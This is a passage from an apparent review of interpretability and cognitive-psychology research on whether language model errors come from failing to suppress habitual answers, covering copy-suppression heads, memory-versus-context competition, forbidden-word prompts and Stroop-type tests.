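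Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Llama 3.2 1B eight examples all labelled "cat" and then described a dog. According to the logit lens, the model favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11 and 0% of the time by layer 14. But every test item was a dog, so middle layers with a general preference for the word "dog" would get the same score. With balanced examples, the figure also fell from nearly 100% to 49% by the end, which suggests the high middle score partly reflects such a preference.

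Liu also used activation patching on another small model, Pythia-1B. Copying attention activity at three layers from a run with properly labelled examples raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in that run. This shows where the labels have their influence, but not that "dog" was already active and being blocked, because the copied activity came from a prompt in which "dog" was one of the labels.

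*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a similar reversal when models count the letters in a word. Probes could read the right count, but late layers moved the output away from it, and the last feed-forward layer alone removed about 7.5% of the right answer's probability. In this case the model suppressed the right answer, so a repair would have to weaken the component responsible or restore what it removed.

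### How many errors could fit

The best-supported estimate for short factual questions comes from the strict cases, where a rival answer beat a right answer that had substantial support. These made up 3% to 10% of errors by instruction-tuned models. Counting every commitment failure raises the share to between 16% and 47%, but the upper figure is probably too high because it includes cases where answers shared a first token and perhaps some correct replies. Even for the strict cases, Yeom and colleagues did not test whether training had made the rival strong, or whether the model had information that should have ruled it out.

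In the other 53% to 84% of errors, the right answer had support below 0.2. Some of these may be failures of suppression in which the right answer lost in an earlier layer or competed with less support, but the output probabilities cannot show how many. This group includes every error in which a single wrong token had more than 80% of the probability. Evidence that the most confident errors are failures of suppression would therefore have to come from inside the network. The clearest reversals found there so far involve misleading examples and letter counting, not facts learned in training.

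## Whether models have parts that suppress wrong answers

A model could avoid a dominant wrong answer without any part that suppresses it, just as the two-pathway Stroop network names the ink colour without suppressing the word. To look for such parts, researchers measure how much each attention head adds to or subtracts from an answer's logit. They then remove the head or change its strength and see whether the answer changes. They have found heads that subtract, but these mostly suppress repetition of words from the prompt, whether or not the repetition would be wrong.

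### A head that works against copying

The best-understood example is in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with only 117 million parameters. When the text so far is "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers favour "love" as the next word, because words that have just appeared often appear again. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed how one head, which they call L10H7 after its layer and number, makes room for "war":

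1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text.
2. The head attends to the place where that word appeared.
3. The head lowers the word's logit.

This is suppression in the strict sense, since the head takes support from "love" and gives none to "war" in particular.

McDougall and colleagues first worked out from the head's weights how it would treat each token in the vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, the head attends to the token more than to any other when the model is predicting it. For 85%, the token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when it attends to that token. These calculations assume the head deals with one token at a time, but the result was similar on real text. When the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten it suppressed most in 78% of cases.

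They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the result with deleting its whole direct effect on the output:

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_deleted

D_kept is the average change in the model's predictions when only the head's copy suppression remains, and D_deleted is the average change when the head's entire effect is removed. The share was 76.9%, although the researchers could not say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

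This mechanism suppresses copied words whether they are right or wrong. When a sentence mentions Mary and John once each and then ends with "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Mary" by copying the name from earlier in the sentence. L10H7 and a second head, L11H10, then make "Mary" less likely, though not by enough to change the answer. On ordinary text, L10H7 still improves the model's predictions overall. It also reduces overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form because they reduce overconfidence, or that they may form to correct crude copying and lower confidence as a side effect.

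A head like this could not have prevented the error about the Java Trench, because "Pacific" does not appear in the question and the head would have had no earlier occurrence to attend to.

Because of copy suppression, removing part of a model can also make that part look less important than it normally is. When the researchers removed the three main heads that copy the right name, L10H7 and L11H10 suppressed that name less because there was less copying to counteract. This weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

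### Heads for memory and heads for context

Copying from the prompt can also compete with recalling a fact. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia-1.4B false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Over about 63,000 combinations of country and city, the model answered with the remembered capital 43% of the time and the city in the prompt 26% of the time.

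The model answered from memory more often for countries that appear frequently in the training text, as we would expect if practice makes a response dominant. It was less likely to copy a common city from the prompt, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir. As models got larger, they relied more on memory, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

Yu and colleagues looked for the attention heads that most strongly favoured either the remembered answer or the one in the prompt. When they multiplied the output of one "memory head" by −0.7, which reverses its effect, answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86% and remembered answers fell to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. The head mostly promotes words related to geography, and the intervention failed on a wider set of facts, making both kinds of answer rarer. The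 head seems to supply one kind of knowledge rather than control whether the model answers from memory or the prompt.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the same competition in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Information about the question first reaches the last position in the prompt, and attention heads in later layers then bring in the competing answers. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention to the city in the false statement made the remembered capital more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name there made it less likely. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement, the model answered correctly 97.6% of the time, apparently by copying the true statement instead of recalling the fact.

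Researchers removed selected heads in eight models. Depending on which heads they removed, answers from memory rose from 50% to 94% on average, or answers from the prompt rose from 50% to 89%.

Neither study demonstrates suppression, because both ranked heads by their effect on the margin between two answers, and a head can change that margin by boosting one answer instead of suppressing the other. Jin and colleagues also checked which answer each head's output favoured, and found that memory heads tended to produce the remembered answer while context heads tended to produce the one in the prompt. This suggests that two sources of support compete, much like the two pathways in the Stroop network.

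The labels may also be too simple, because one head can do more than one job. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically, for a simplified transformer, that ordinary training can make a single head carry both memory and context. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several right answers, which a model must give without repeating any. The models promoted all the answers and suppressed those they had already given, and most heads did some of both.

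### Remembering by lowering the copy

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found a case in which a model favours a remembered fact mainly by suppressing an answer copied from the prompt. They used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the copied answer, here "Google", 96% of the time.

Heads L10H7 and L11H10, the same two that suppress copying in ordinary text, contributed almost 70% of the internal support for "Apple" over "Google". Both attend mainly to "Google", not to "iPhone", and they suppress "Google" without specifically supporting "Apple".

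When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. About five in six of the model's few factual answers therefore depended on these heads suppressing the copied word. On nearly all the other prompts, the suppression at its normal strength was too weak to produce a factual answer. When the researchers multiplied the two heads' attention to the copied word by five, the share of factual answers rose to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to about 50%.

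This closely resembles the suppression view, because part of the model counteracts a strong competing answer too weakly. But "Google" is strong because the prompt has just stated it, not because training has tied it to the iPhone. Training has made the habit of repeating dominant. The word "Redefine" is also arguably an instruction to answer "Google", so it is debatable whether "Apple" is the right answer.

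### Falsehoods or copying in general

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated these experiments in 2025. Both confirmed that the heads affect the outcome, but their further tests make it unlikely that the heads detect falsehoods.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, replaced the false statement in each prompt with a true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Strengthening the heads reduced accuracy, which would not be expected if they opposed only falsehoods. GPT-2 small's accuracy dropped below 90% when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy also fell below 70% at ten times the normal strength, and the model often continued with "the" or "also". These strengths are artificial, but the sentences about Mary and John show that the heads in GPT-2 small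 work against right answers at normal strength too.

The team also found that in 62% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the subject contained the right answer, as a product name often contains the company's name. With the heads at ten times their normal strength, the model gave the right answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither the right answer nor the copied one. Suppression alone should have this effect when the right answer does not rank second. Pythia-6.9B depended less on having the answer in the subject. On prompts without it, strengthening the heads raised the model's share of right answers from about 30% to 40%.

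Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that GPT-2 small could complete correctly without the false statement. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that the right answer was the model's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. For the rest, failing to give the fact does not show a failure of suppression, since the model may not have known it.

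After correcting this, Dotsinski and colleagues kept the false statement but replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 small gave the true answer 49.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% when the prompt repeated the sentence. Strengthening the two heads fivefold had raised the rate for repeated sentences to only 46%. The comparison is rough because the questions formed a smaller and slightly different set, but much of the copied answer's strength evidently came from the exact repetition.

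Their results for the newer Llama 3.1 8B were much weaker. Disabling the head that most favoured the copied answer and strengthening the two that most favoured the fact raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Suppression may be spread over more heads in this model, or the logit lens may fail to find the right ones.

A head's effect can also depend on the topic. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favours the copied answer when the answer is a place and the remembered answer when it is a language. Its effect averaged over all topics is close to zero, so a search for generally important heads would miss it.

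### Copying develops first

If suppression corrects crude copying, copying should appear earlier in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested this with sentences like the one about Mary and John. A model that guessed between the two names would be right half the time, but Pythia models do worse than that early in training. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy fell to 32% after 2,000 training steps, because it more often predicted the repeated name, and later recovered to nearly 100%. Meanwhile, its general ability to predict text kept improving. Nine other training runs of the same model showed the same dip.

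Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that were already copying the repeated name at the low point. When they replaced the heads' output with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated, the margin moved towards the right name in the 160-million, 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models.

In the smallest of the three models, the head that does most to support the right name after full training lowers the repeated name's score and gives 93% of its attention to that name's second appearance. The same head gave that appearance less than 1% of its attention at the low point and 85% a thousand training steps later.

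In the strongest test, the researchers put the fully trained head's parameters into the early model and left everything else unchanged. In the smallest model, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. Across the three models, the transplant produced 35% to 68% of the margin improvement that the rest of training brought, so the lack of suppression was a large part of the problem but not all of it. Removing the head from the fully trained small model cut the margin from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one 78% of the time.

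Suppression supports the right answer here, but Dahiya and Blondin chose the head for that reason. In the same kind of sentence, the head L10H7 in GPT-2 small lowers the right name's score. Copying also developed first in two GPT-2 models that another group had trained separately, and it is still unknown why.

### Forbidding the natural answer

The heads described so far act without explicit instruction. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the independent researcher Shailesh Rana studied prompts that forbid the answer a model would naturally give. As in the Stroop task, the input both cues the habitual answer and includes an instruction not to give it.

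Rana assembled 2,500 prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with one natural one-word answer. Some asked for facts, such as the capital of France, and others were idioms to complete, such as "Spill the ___". Each prompt asked for exactly one English word, and a second version also banned the natural answer. Rana measured the natural answer's probability without the ban, here called its prior probability, and then drew 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all.

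| Prior probability of the word | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

A logistic curve fits the overall trend:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2.76 P₀ − 2.95)))

where P₀ is the prior probability. The curve rises from 5% when P₀ is 0 to 45% when it is 1. But prompts with the same prior probability varied a lot, so something besides the strength of the habit must decide whether the ban works in a particular case.

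Rana compared successes with failures, counting a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer under the ban contained the forbidden word. Among words with a prior probability of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures.

Part of that gap follows from the definition of success. A word that is no longer the most probable answer must have a probability below 0.5, so a success in this group requires a drop of at least about 0.3. The average drop was three times that minimum, which suggests that when the ban works, it usually works almost completely.

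For words with a prior probability below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures. Contrary to what Rana argues, this change of direction nearly follows from the definition, because a word that starts so low can normally become the top answer only by gaining probability. The more informative result is that such failures happened at all, in about 6% of the prompts in that group.

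### Where the ban takes effect

Measured with the logit lens, the forbidden word has almost no probability in layers 0 to 21 of Qwen and emerges in the last six, layers 22 to 27. When the word has a high prior probability, its probability in those six layers looks similar in successes and failures without the ban. With the ban, it peaks around layer 25 and then falls in successes, but keeps rising in failures.

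For the same words, Rana measured what each part of the last layer added to the forbidden word's logit when the ban was in place. Attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures, while the feed-forward layer added 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. Whether the ban worked thus had less to do with how much attention lowered the logit than with how much the feed-forward layer raised it. These measurements cover only the forbidden word, so they do not show how the alternative answers fared.

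To test cause and effect, Rana used activation patching on 250 of the prompts, replacing the residual stream at the position where the answer begins with the one from the run without the ban, one layer at a time. In successes, patching after the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. This undoes the ban because the final state determines the answer. Patching after layer 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07. Layers 26 and 27 could therefore apply most of the suppression by themselves, presumably by reading the ban from its place in the prompt.

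When the ban failed, the replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so in this sample the ban had made the word more likely on average. The sample gave extra weight to failures among words with low prior probabilities, where this increase is typical.

For words with a high prior probability, the model's attention to "Do not" and to the forbidden word was almost the same in failures as in successes, so it did not fail by overlooking the ban. It attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of all failures and 93% of successes. An earlier version of the paper sorted failures into types without checking how often the same signs appeared in successes. The attention figures are averages over all heads, so a few specialised heads could still behave differently.

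This experiment meets the conditions of the suppression view better than trivia questions do, since the rule is in the prompt and often makes the habitual answer less likely, though not always by enough to prevent it. But for the factual prompts, the forbidden answer is true, so the model's error is breaking a rule rather than saying something false. All the results also come from one model of moderate size.

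### Whether naming a word makes it more available

People who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more. A ban could similarly make a language model more likely to produce the forbidden word, because it puts the word into the prompt. In Rana's experiment, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Some of that difference again comes from sorting prompts by whether the model produced the word. Naming the word is a risk, but it does not explain most failures. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough, and in the remaining 33% it changed the probability little.

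In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told models not to mention something, then inserted other text. The forbidden idea became more available immediately after the instruction, and more so when the inserted text was longer or related in meaning. Repetition helped the models suppress it. Mann and colleagues traced the increase to a few attention heads in the middle layers that amplified the forbidden word, while earlier layers suppressed it. GPT-2 small has the opposite order, with copying in early layers and suppression in late ones, so these findings do not point to one common arrangement.

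Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used probes to measure how easily they could detect a concept in a model's internal activity. One prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe an Arctic environment. Other versions also told it to include a white bear or not to mention one. The concept was generally easiest to detect when requested, somewhat harder when forbidden, and much harder when the prompt did not bring it up. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B showed the same order when the ban described the concept without naming it. So the bans generally did not have the full white-bear effect, which would have made the concept easier to detect when forbidden than when requested.

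A prompt that names or describes a concept naturally leaves traces of it, so these results do not require forbidding the concept to have any special effect. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) likewise links certain attention heads to distraction by the prompt, in a setting where the prompt does not conflict with the model's memory.

The bans in Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment also worked. Llama never used the forbidden terms, although it used them in 10% of answers when the prompt didn't mention the concept. The answers were only very slightly closer in meaning to the concept with a ban than without one. Qwen's failure rate was much higher, probably because the tasks differed. A model can easily describe the Arctic without mentioning a white bear, but it has few other one-word answers to a question about the capital of France.

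### When memory dominates and when copying does

The studies differ in which answer is dominant as well as in what, if anything, suppresses it.

| Study | Model | What competes | What suppresses | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | GPT-2 small | A word already in the text against other continuations | L10H7 lowers the repeated word | Copy suppression alone preserves 76.9% of the head's direct effect |
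| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Remembered capital (usually stronger) against the one in the prompt | None shown | Reversing a memory head raises answers from the prompt from 26% to 86% |
| Jin and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-2 XL | Remembered capital against the one in the prompt, about equal | None shown | Removing heads raises answers from memory to 94%, or from the prompt to 89% |
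| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Copied falsehood (much stronger) against a remembered fact | L10H7 and L11H10 lower the copy | Removing both cuts factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65% |
| Campregher and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Copied true statement against other continuations | The same two heads lower the true answer | Strengthening them tenfold cuts accuracy below 70% |
| Dotsinski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Copied falsehood (stronger) against a remembered fact | No strongly specialised heads found | Changing the leading heads raises factual answers from 15% to 22% |
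| Dahiya and Blondin | Pythia, three sizes | Repeated name (stronger early in training) against the right name | One late-developing head in each model | Transplanting it brings 35% to 68% of the later improvement |
| *Semantic Gravity Wells* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Natural answer against a ban | Layers 22 to 27, with no single head identified | Undoing the ban's effect late in the network restores the word in successes |

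Models usually answered from memory in Yu and colleagues' prompts, but nearly always copied from the prompt in Ortu and colleagues'. A head that opposes copying helps when the prompt is false and memory is right, but does harm when the prompt is right. It would do harm in the altered riddle, where the right answer, "father", appears in the prompt. If a model began to favour "father", a head like L10H7 would lower that word's probability, so strengthening the head could make the error more likely.

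The Java Trench question names neither ocean, so the conflict is between two memories. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines conflicts of this kind and finds that the most influential heads are mostly in the last layers. This suggests where the model settles the conflict, but not whether any head suppresses the wrong memory. None of the studies in the table identifies a head that suppresses a false memory in favor of a true one.

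## Stroop-type tests of whether stronger habits cause more errors

If the suppression view is right, a stronger competing habit should cause more errors. The Stroop task suits this test because models that accept images have had far more training in reading words than in naming the colour of the print. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave the task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2026, with further tests of newer models.

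### Long lists of coloured words

Each model received an image of a list of one to 40 items and had to read the words or name the colours. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, an article based partly on an interview with Patel, describes five kinds of list: colour words that matched their ink, colour words that conflicted with it, a mix of the two, neutral words from office life, and strings of X.

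On the conflicting lists, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40, according to PNAS Nexus' news release, *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate on longer lists than GPT-4o did, but got only 24% right with 40 words. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that GPT-4o scored 22% and Claude 76% with 20 words, and that people score about 95%, even in tests that last up to an hour.

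In mixed lists, accuracy on the conflicting words fell further, to nearly zero. Dolan's figures of 1% for GPT-4o at 20 and 40 words, and 10% for Claude at 40 words, probably come from these lists. People also show more interference when many of the words match their ink color.

In January 2025, the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten conflicting words without any instructions. The model recognised the Stroop task and began pairing words with colours, but it still got three of the ten colours wrong.

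Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack executive control, also called cognitive control. In the abstract of the published paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, they call transformer attention "fundamentally limited" in its capacity to resolve conflict over long contexts. Patel told Dolan that a transformer has no explicit mechanism for giving a rule priority over competing responses from the start, so an instruction only weakens the habit of reading.

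Both models are transformers, yet on 20-word lists one scored 22% and the other 76%, so the architecture alone does not determine when performance collapses. Patel accepts that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, but he would count this as skill at one task rather than general control.

### Reading the word or losing the place

The other lists help test whether long lists simply strain a model's vision or make it lose its place. The models read the words almost perfectly. They were also nearly perfect at naming the colours of the strings of X, which required them to see each colour and keep track of its position. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, each string had as many letters as the colour word it replaced. Matching words were a little harder than strings of X, and accuracy on them dropped at 40 words.

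The mixed lists also suggest that the models were reading the words instead of naming their colours. A model that had lost track of its position in the list would name the colour of some other word, and with six colours, for example, it would be right by chance about one time in six. Accuracy near zero is well below that, and is what we would expect from reading the words.

These checks don't rule out one version of the visual explanation, in which the impression of the ink gets fainter as the list gets longer. Even a faint impression would be enough to name the ink of a string of Xs, which offers no competing colour name, but it might not be enough for a colour word.

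Under the suppression view's formula, if every error consists of reading the word, a fall in accuracy from 91% to 15% means that the margin between ink and word shifted by about 4 units, from 2.3 in favour of the ink to 1.7 against it. The cause may be weaker control (a lower *c*), as Patel and colleagues argue, or less support for the ink (a lower *r*). The output probabilities for strings of X at each length would show whether support for the ink was already falling while the answers were still right.

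The lists also vary in length but not in the strength of the reading habit, so they show that a habit can cause errors, but not that a stronger habit causes more of them.

In September 2025, the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only "slight" improvements, according to TechRadar. In thinking mode, GPT-5 could do the task without errors by writing and running a program. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like blurring your vision so as not to read the words. That is fair if the aim is to measure control, but the program would suit someone who only needs the colours. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so these scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

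Researchers have also found Stroop interference in smaller open models that accept images. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that telling Qwen2-VL-7B to ignore the word lowered its accuracy. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) and *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) also use Stroop-type tasks.

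### A text version for 54 models

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models, with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. Their Stroop task requires no vision because a written colour label replaces the ink. The model has to report the label and ignore the word. It answers one trial at a time, so it does not have to keep its place while writing out a long list.

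| | Right on matching trials | Right on conflicting trials | Gave the word on conflicting trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

Conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 37 percentage points and people's by only 5. The models gave the word in about 84% of their errors on conflicting trials, compared with 56% for people.

The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters came much closer to people. Their scores fell about 9 points under conflict, which differed from the drop in people by 4 points (interval −3 to 14). Nine models are too few to show how interference depends on size, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend across the whole set. But these nine are transformers that answered without thinking, so their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such models fundamentally cannot resolve these conflicts, at least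 when the trials come one at a time.

However, replacing ink with a label largely removes the difference in practice that makes reading dominant, because the model has to read both the word and the label. Many errors in the text version may come from picking the wrong one of the two words in the prompt rather than from a strong habit.

The flanker task gives some reason to suspect this. In that task, the right answer is the direction of the middle arrow in a row, and the arrows around it may point the other way. Conflict raised the models' error rate by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, which is not a reliable difference. But two thirds of the models failed to beat chance even when all the arrows pointed the same way, and conflict can do little to lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing. Among the 18 models that did beat chance, conflict raised the error rate by 32 points more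 than it did in people. The equivalent difference on the Stroop task was 35 points, among 51 models.

Surrounding arrows distracted the models that could do the task about as much as colour words did, although training does not obviously make reporting the surrounding arrows a stronger response than reporting the middle one. Some of these models may also have misunderstood the task. For example, a model that reports the most common arrow direction would get every matching trial right and every conflicting trial wrong.

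de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, describe control as the weak point of the models they tested. Hou and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that models have a single ability of this kind. Their third control task was go/no-go, in which one signal calls for a response and another for holding back. None of the nine largest models ever responded when it should have held back, while people did so 21% of the time, though under time pressure that a text version cannot reproduce.

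Hou and colleagues also sorted the 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control, and tested whether a model's score on one task could be better predicted using its scores on the others in the group. Using those scores reduced the prediction error by only 3%, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. The models' Stroop scores correlated at 0.44 with their scores for repeating strings of digits, compared with 0.06 in people. A poor Stroop score may therefore reflect a model's general difficulty in following instructions as much as any specific weakness in overriding habits.

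### Redefining a familiar word

To test whether stronger habits cause more errors, researchers need to measure the habit's strength for each item. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, did this with prompts that give a familiar word a temporary meaning. In one example, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete a sentence with a word related to "doctor" under that glossary. Wang treats "forest" as the right answer and "hospital" as the habitual one.

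The neutral version replaces "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class", in both the definition and the question. Everything else stays the same, including the two answers. If a model generally gives "hospital" a higher probability than "forest", this affects both versions, so comparing them cancels it out and leaves the effect of having "doctor" in the prompt.

Wang scores each prompt by how strongly the model prefers the right answer,

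S = log P(right) − log P(habitual)

and defines interference as the preference that the familiar word takes away:

Δ = average S with neutral words − S with the familiar word

The logarithms are natural ones, so an interference of 1 divides the odds of the right answer against the habitual one by about 2.7.

For the small instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-2B, S was 8.03 with "doctor" and 16.78 with "class". The average over six neutral words was 16.64, so the interference was 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61. "Doctor" therefore reduced the odds of "forest" over "hospital" by a factor of about 5,500, from about 17 million to one to about 3,000 to one, but the model still strongly favored "forest".

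This is interference without an error, as when a person names the ink color slowly but correctly. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

Wang tested 176 redefinitions in four wordings on 11 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Every model showed interference on average, from 1.31 in the tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which means the familiar word typically made the odds about 4 to 15 times worse. Interference was greatest (3.15) when the prompt presented the new meaning as the rule of a game, and smallest (1.75) when the new meaning came from a technical document.

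### Habit strength as a predictor

Wang measured the habit by removing the definition and asking for a word related to "doctor". Habit strength is the model's preference for "hospital" over "forest" on this prompt, log P(habitual) − log P(right). Interference grew with habit strength in three of the four kinds of redefinition.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Habitual answer | Average interference | Extra interference per unit of habit strength |
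|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | "hospital" | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Another sense or a name | "jaguar" means "car" | "animal" | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | "sewing" | 2.54 | 0.185 |
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | "tiny" | 1.16 | 0.026 (not reliable) |

These estimates adjust for differences in word frequency, wording, model size and several other factors. Across all four kinds combined, the increase was 0.114 per unit. A more cautious analysis that allowed for variation between items and between models gave an interval from 0.01 to 0.21, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is still unclear. With the other factors equal, larger models and instruction-tuned models showed less interference, which fits the better Stroop scores of Hou and colleagues' largest models.

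The definition seems to weaken the habit considerably without removing it. In the three kinds of redefinition that showed an effect, each extra unit of habit strength lowered the preference for the right answer by 0.15 to 0.20 units. The drop should be about one unit if the definition only added a fixed amount of support for "forest" and left the pull towards "hospital" unchanged. However, errors in measuring habit strength would also make the relationship look weaker.

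Opposites were meant to be the closest match to the Stroop task, but habit strength made no reliable difference for them. This may be because these prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the others asked for a related word. It may also be because "small" brings "big" to mind almost as readily as it does "tiny", so the familiar word supports both answers. The tuned Gemma-2-9B preferred the right answer slightly more with the familiar word than with a neutral one, which would make sense if the old association was helping.

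Wang's score compares only two answers, although a model that wrote "tree" would arguably have followed the glossary too. Greater interference also doesn't always mean more errors, as the "doctor" example shows. *Semantic Gravity Wells* partly addresses these problems with its forbidden-word experiment, which counted actual violations and found that they were more common for stronger habits.

However, both studies compare different words, and words with strong associations may differ from others in ways the analysis does not capture. A more direct test would train one model on the same association for different lengths of time, as MacLeod and Dunbar did when they taught people colour names for shapes, and measure how often the model gives the trained response when a different one is correct.

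Wang cites two other papers from 2026 on related failures. *When Models Ignore Definitions*, by Thota and colleagues, documents errors that models make when a prompt redefines formal expressions. *The Override Gap*, by Cheng and colleagues, studies a method in which a second network generates changes to a model's weights so that it can adopt new information immediately. The model was more likely to keep the old answer if it had preferred that answer more strongly before the change. The link between habit strength and failure therefore also appears when the correction is in the weights rather than the prompt.

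### Lowering the habitual answer is not enough

Wang also used activation patching to test what could restore the lost preference for the right answer. These tests covered only opposites, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Wang ran the neutral version of each prompt, copied its residual stream at three positions, and inserted the copies into the run with the familiar word. For "small means big", the positions were "small" in the definition, "big" in the definition, and "small" in the question.

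If M is the logit of the right answer minus that of the habitual one, then

recovery = (M_patched − M_conflict) / (M_neutral − M_conflict)

A recovery of 1 means the patch restored the whole margin, and 0 means it made no difference. Patching all three positions gave a recovery of 0.92 to 1.06. Patching only the two occurrences of the familiar word, in the same layer, gave 0.59 to 0.89.

Wang then kept the patches for "small" the same but took the activity for "big" from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and its average was below zero in every model, so the patch usually left the right answer further behind than before. The table shows how the two patches changed each logit.

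| Model | Right answer: same item | Right answer: different item | Habitual answer: same item | Habitual answer: different item | Margin: same item | Margin: different item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.39 | −12.79 | −3.13 | −5.34 | +1.74 | −7.45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned | −6.97 | −16.48 | −11.05 | −13.70 | +4.08 | −2.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.17 | −8.04 | −3.72 | −6.02 | +3.89 | −2.03 |
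| Gemma-2-2B, tuned | −1.78 | −16.92 | −5.60 | −8.03 | +3.83 | −8.89 |
| OLMo-1B | −1.38 | −7.68 | −3.41 | −5.50 | +2.03 | −2.19 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the patch from the same item lowered the habitual answer's score by 3.72 and hardly changed the right answer's score. The patch from a different item lowered the habitual answer's score by 6.02 but the right answer's by 8.04, so the margin got worse. The same happened in every model. Measuring only the habitual answer would therefore have made the harmful patch look better.

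This result counts against trying to repair errors by suppression alone. Suppressing the habitual answer helps only if the right answer keeps its support, and an intervention inside the network can easily weaken both answers. Boosting acts directly on the support for the right answer, so to that extent the result favours it.

But the experiment does not show that boosting restored the margin. The successful patch raised the right answer's logit in only one model, by 0.17, and lowered it in the other four. The margin improved because the habitual answer's logit fell further, which looks like suppression.

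We would need a neutral third word as a reference to tell from the raw logits whether the patch suppressed the habitual answer or boosted the right one, but Wang gives the changes for only these two answers. In OLMo-1B, for example, the logit of the right answer fell by 1.38 and that of the habitual one by 3.41. If every other token's logit also fell by 3.41, the patch in effect boosted the right answer by 2.03 and left the habitual one unchanged. If the other logits did not change, the patch suppressed the habitual answer and slightly weakened the right one.

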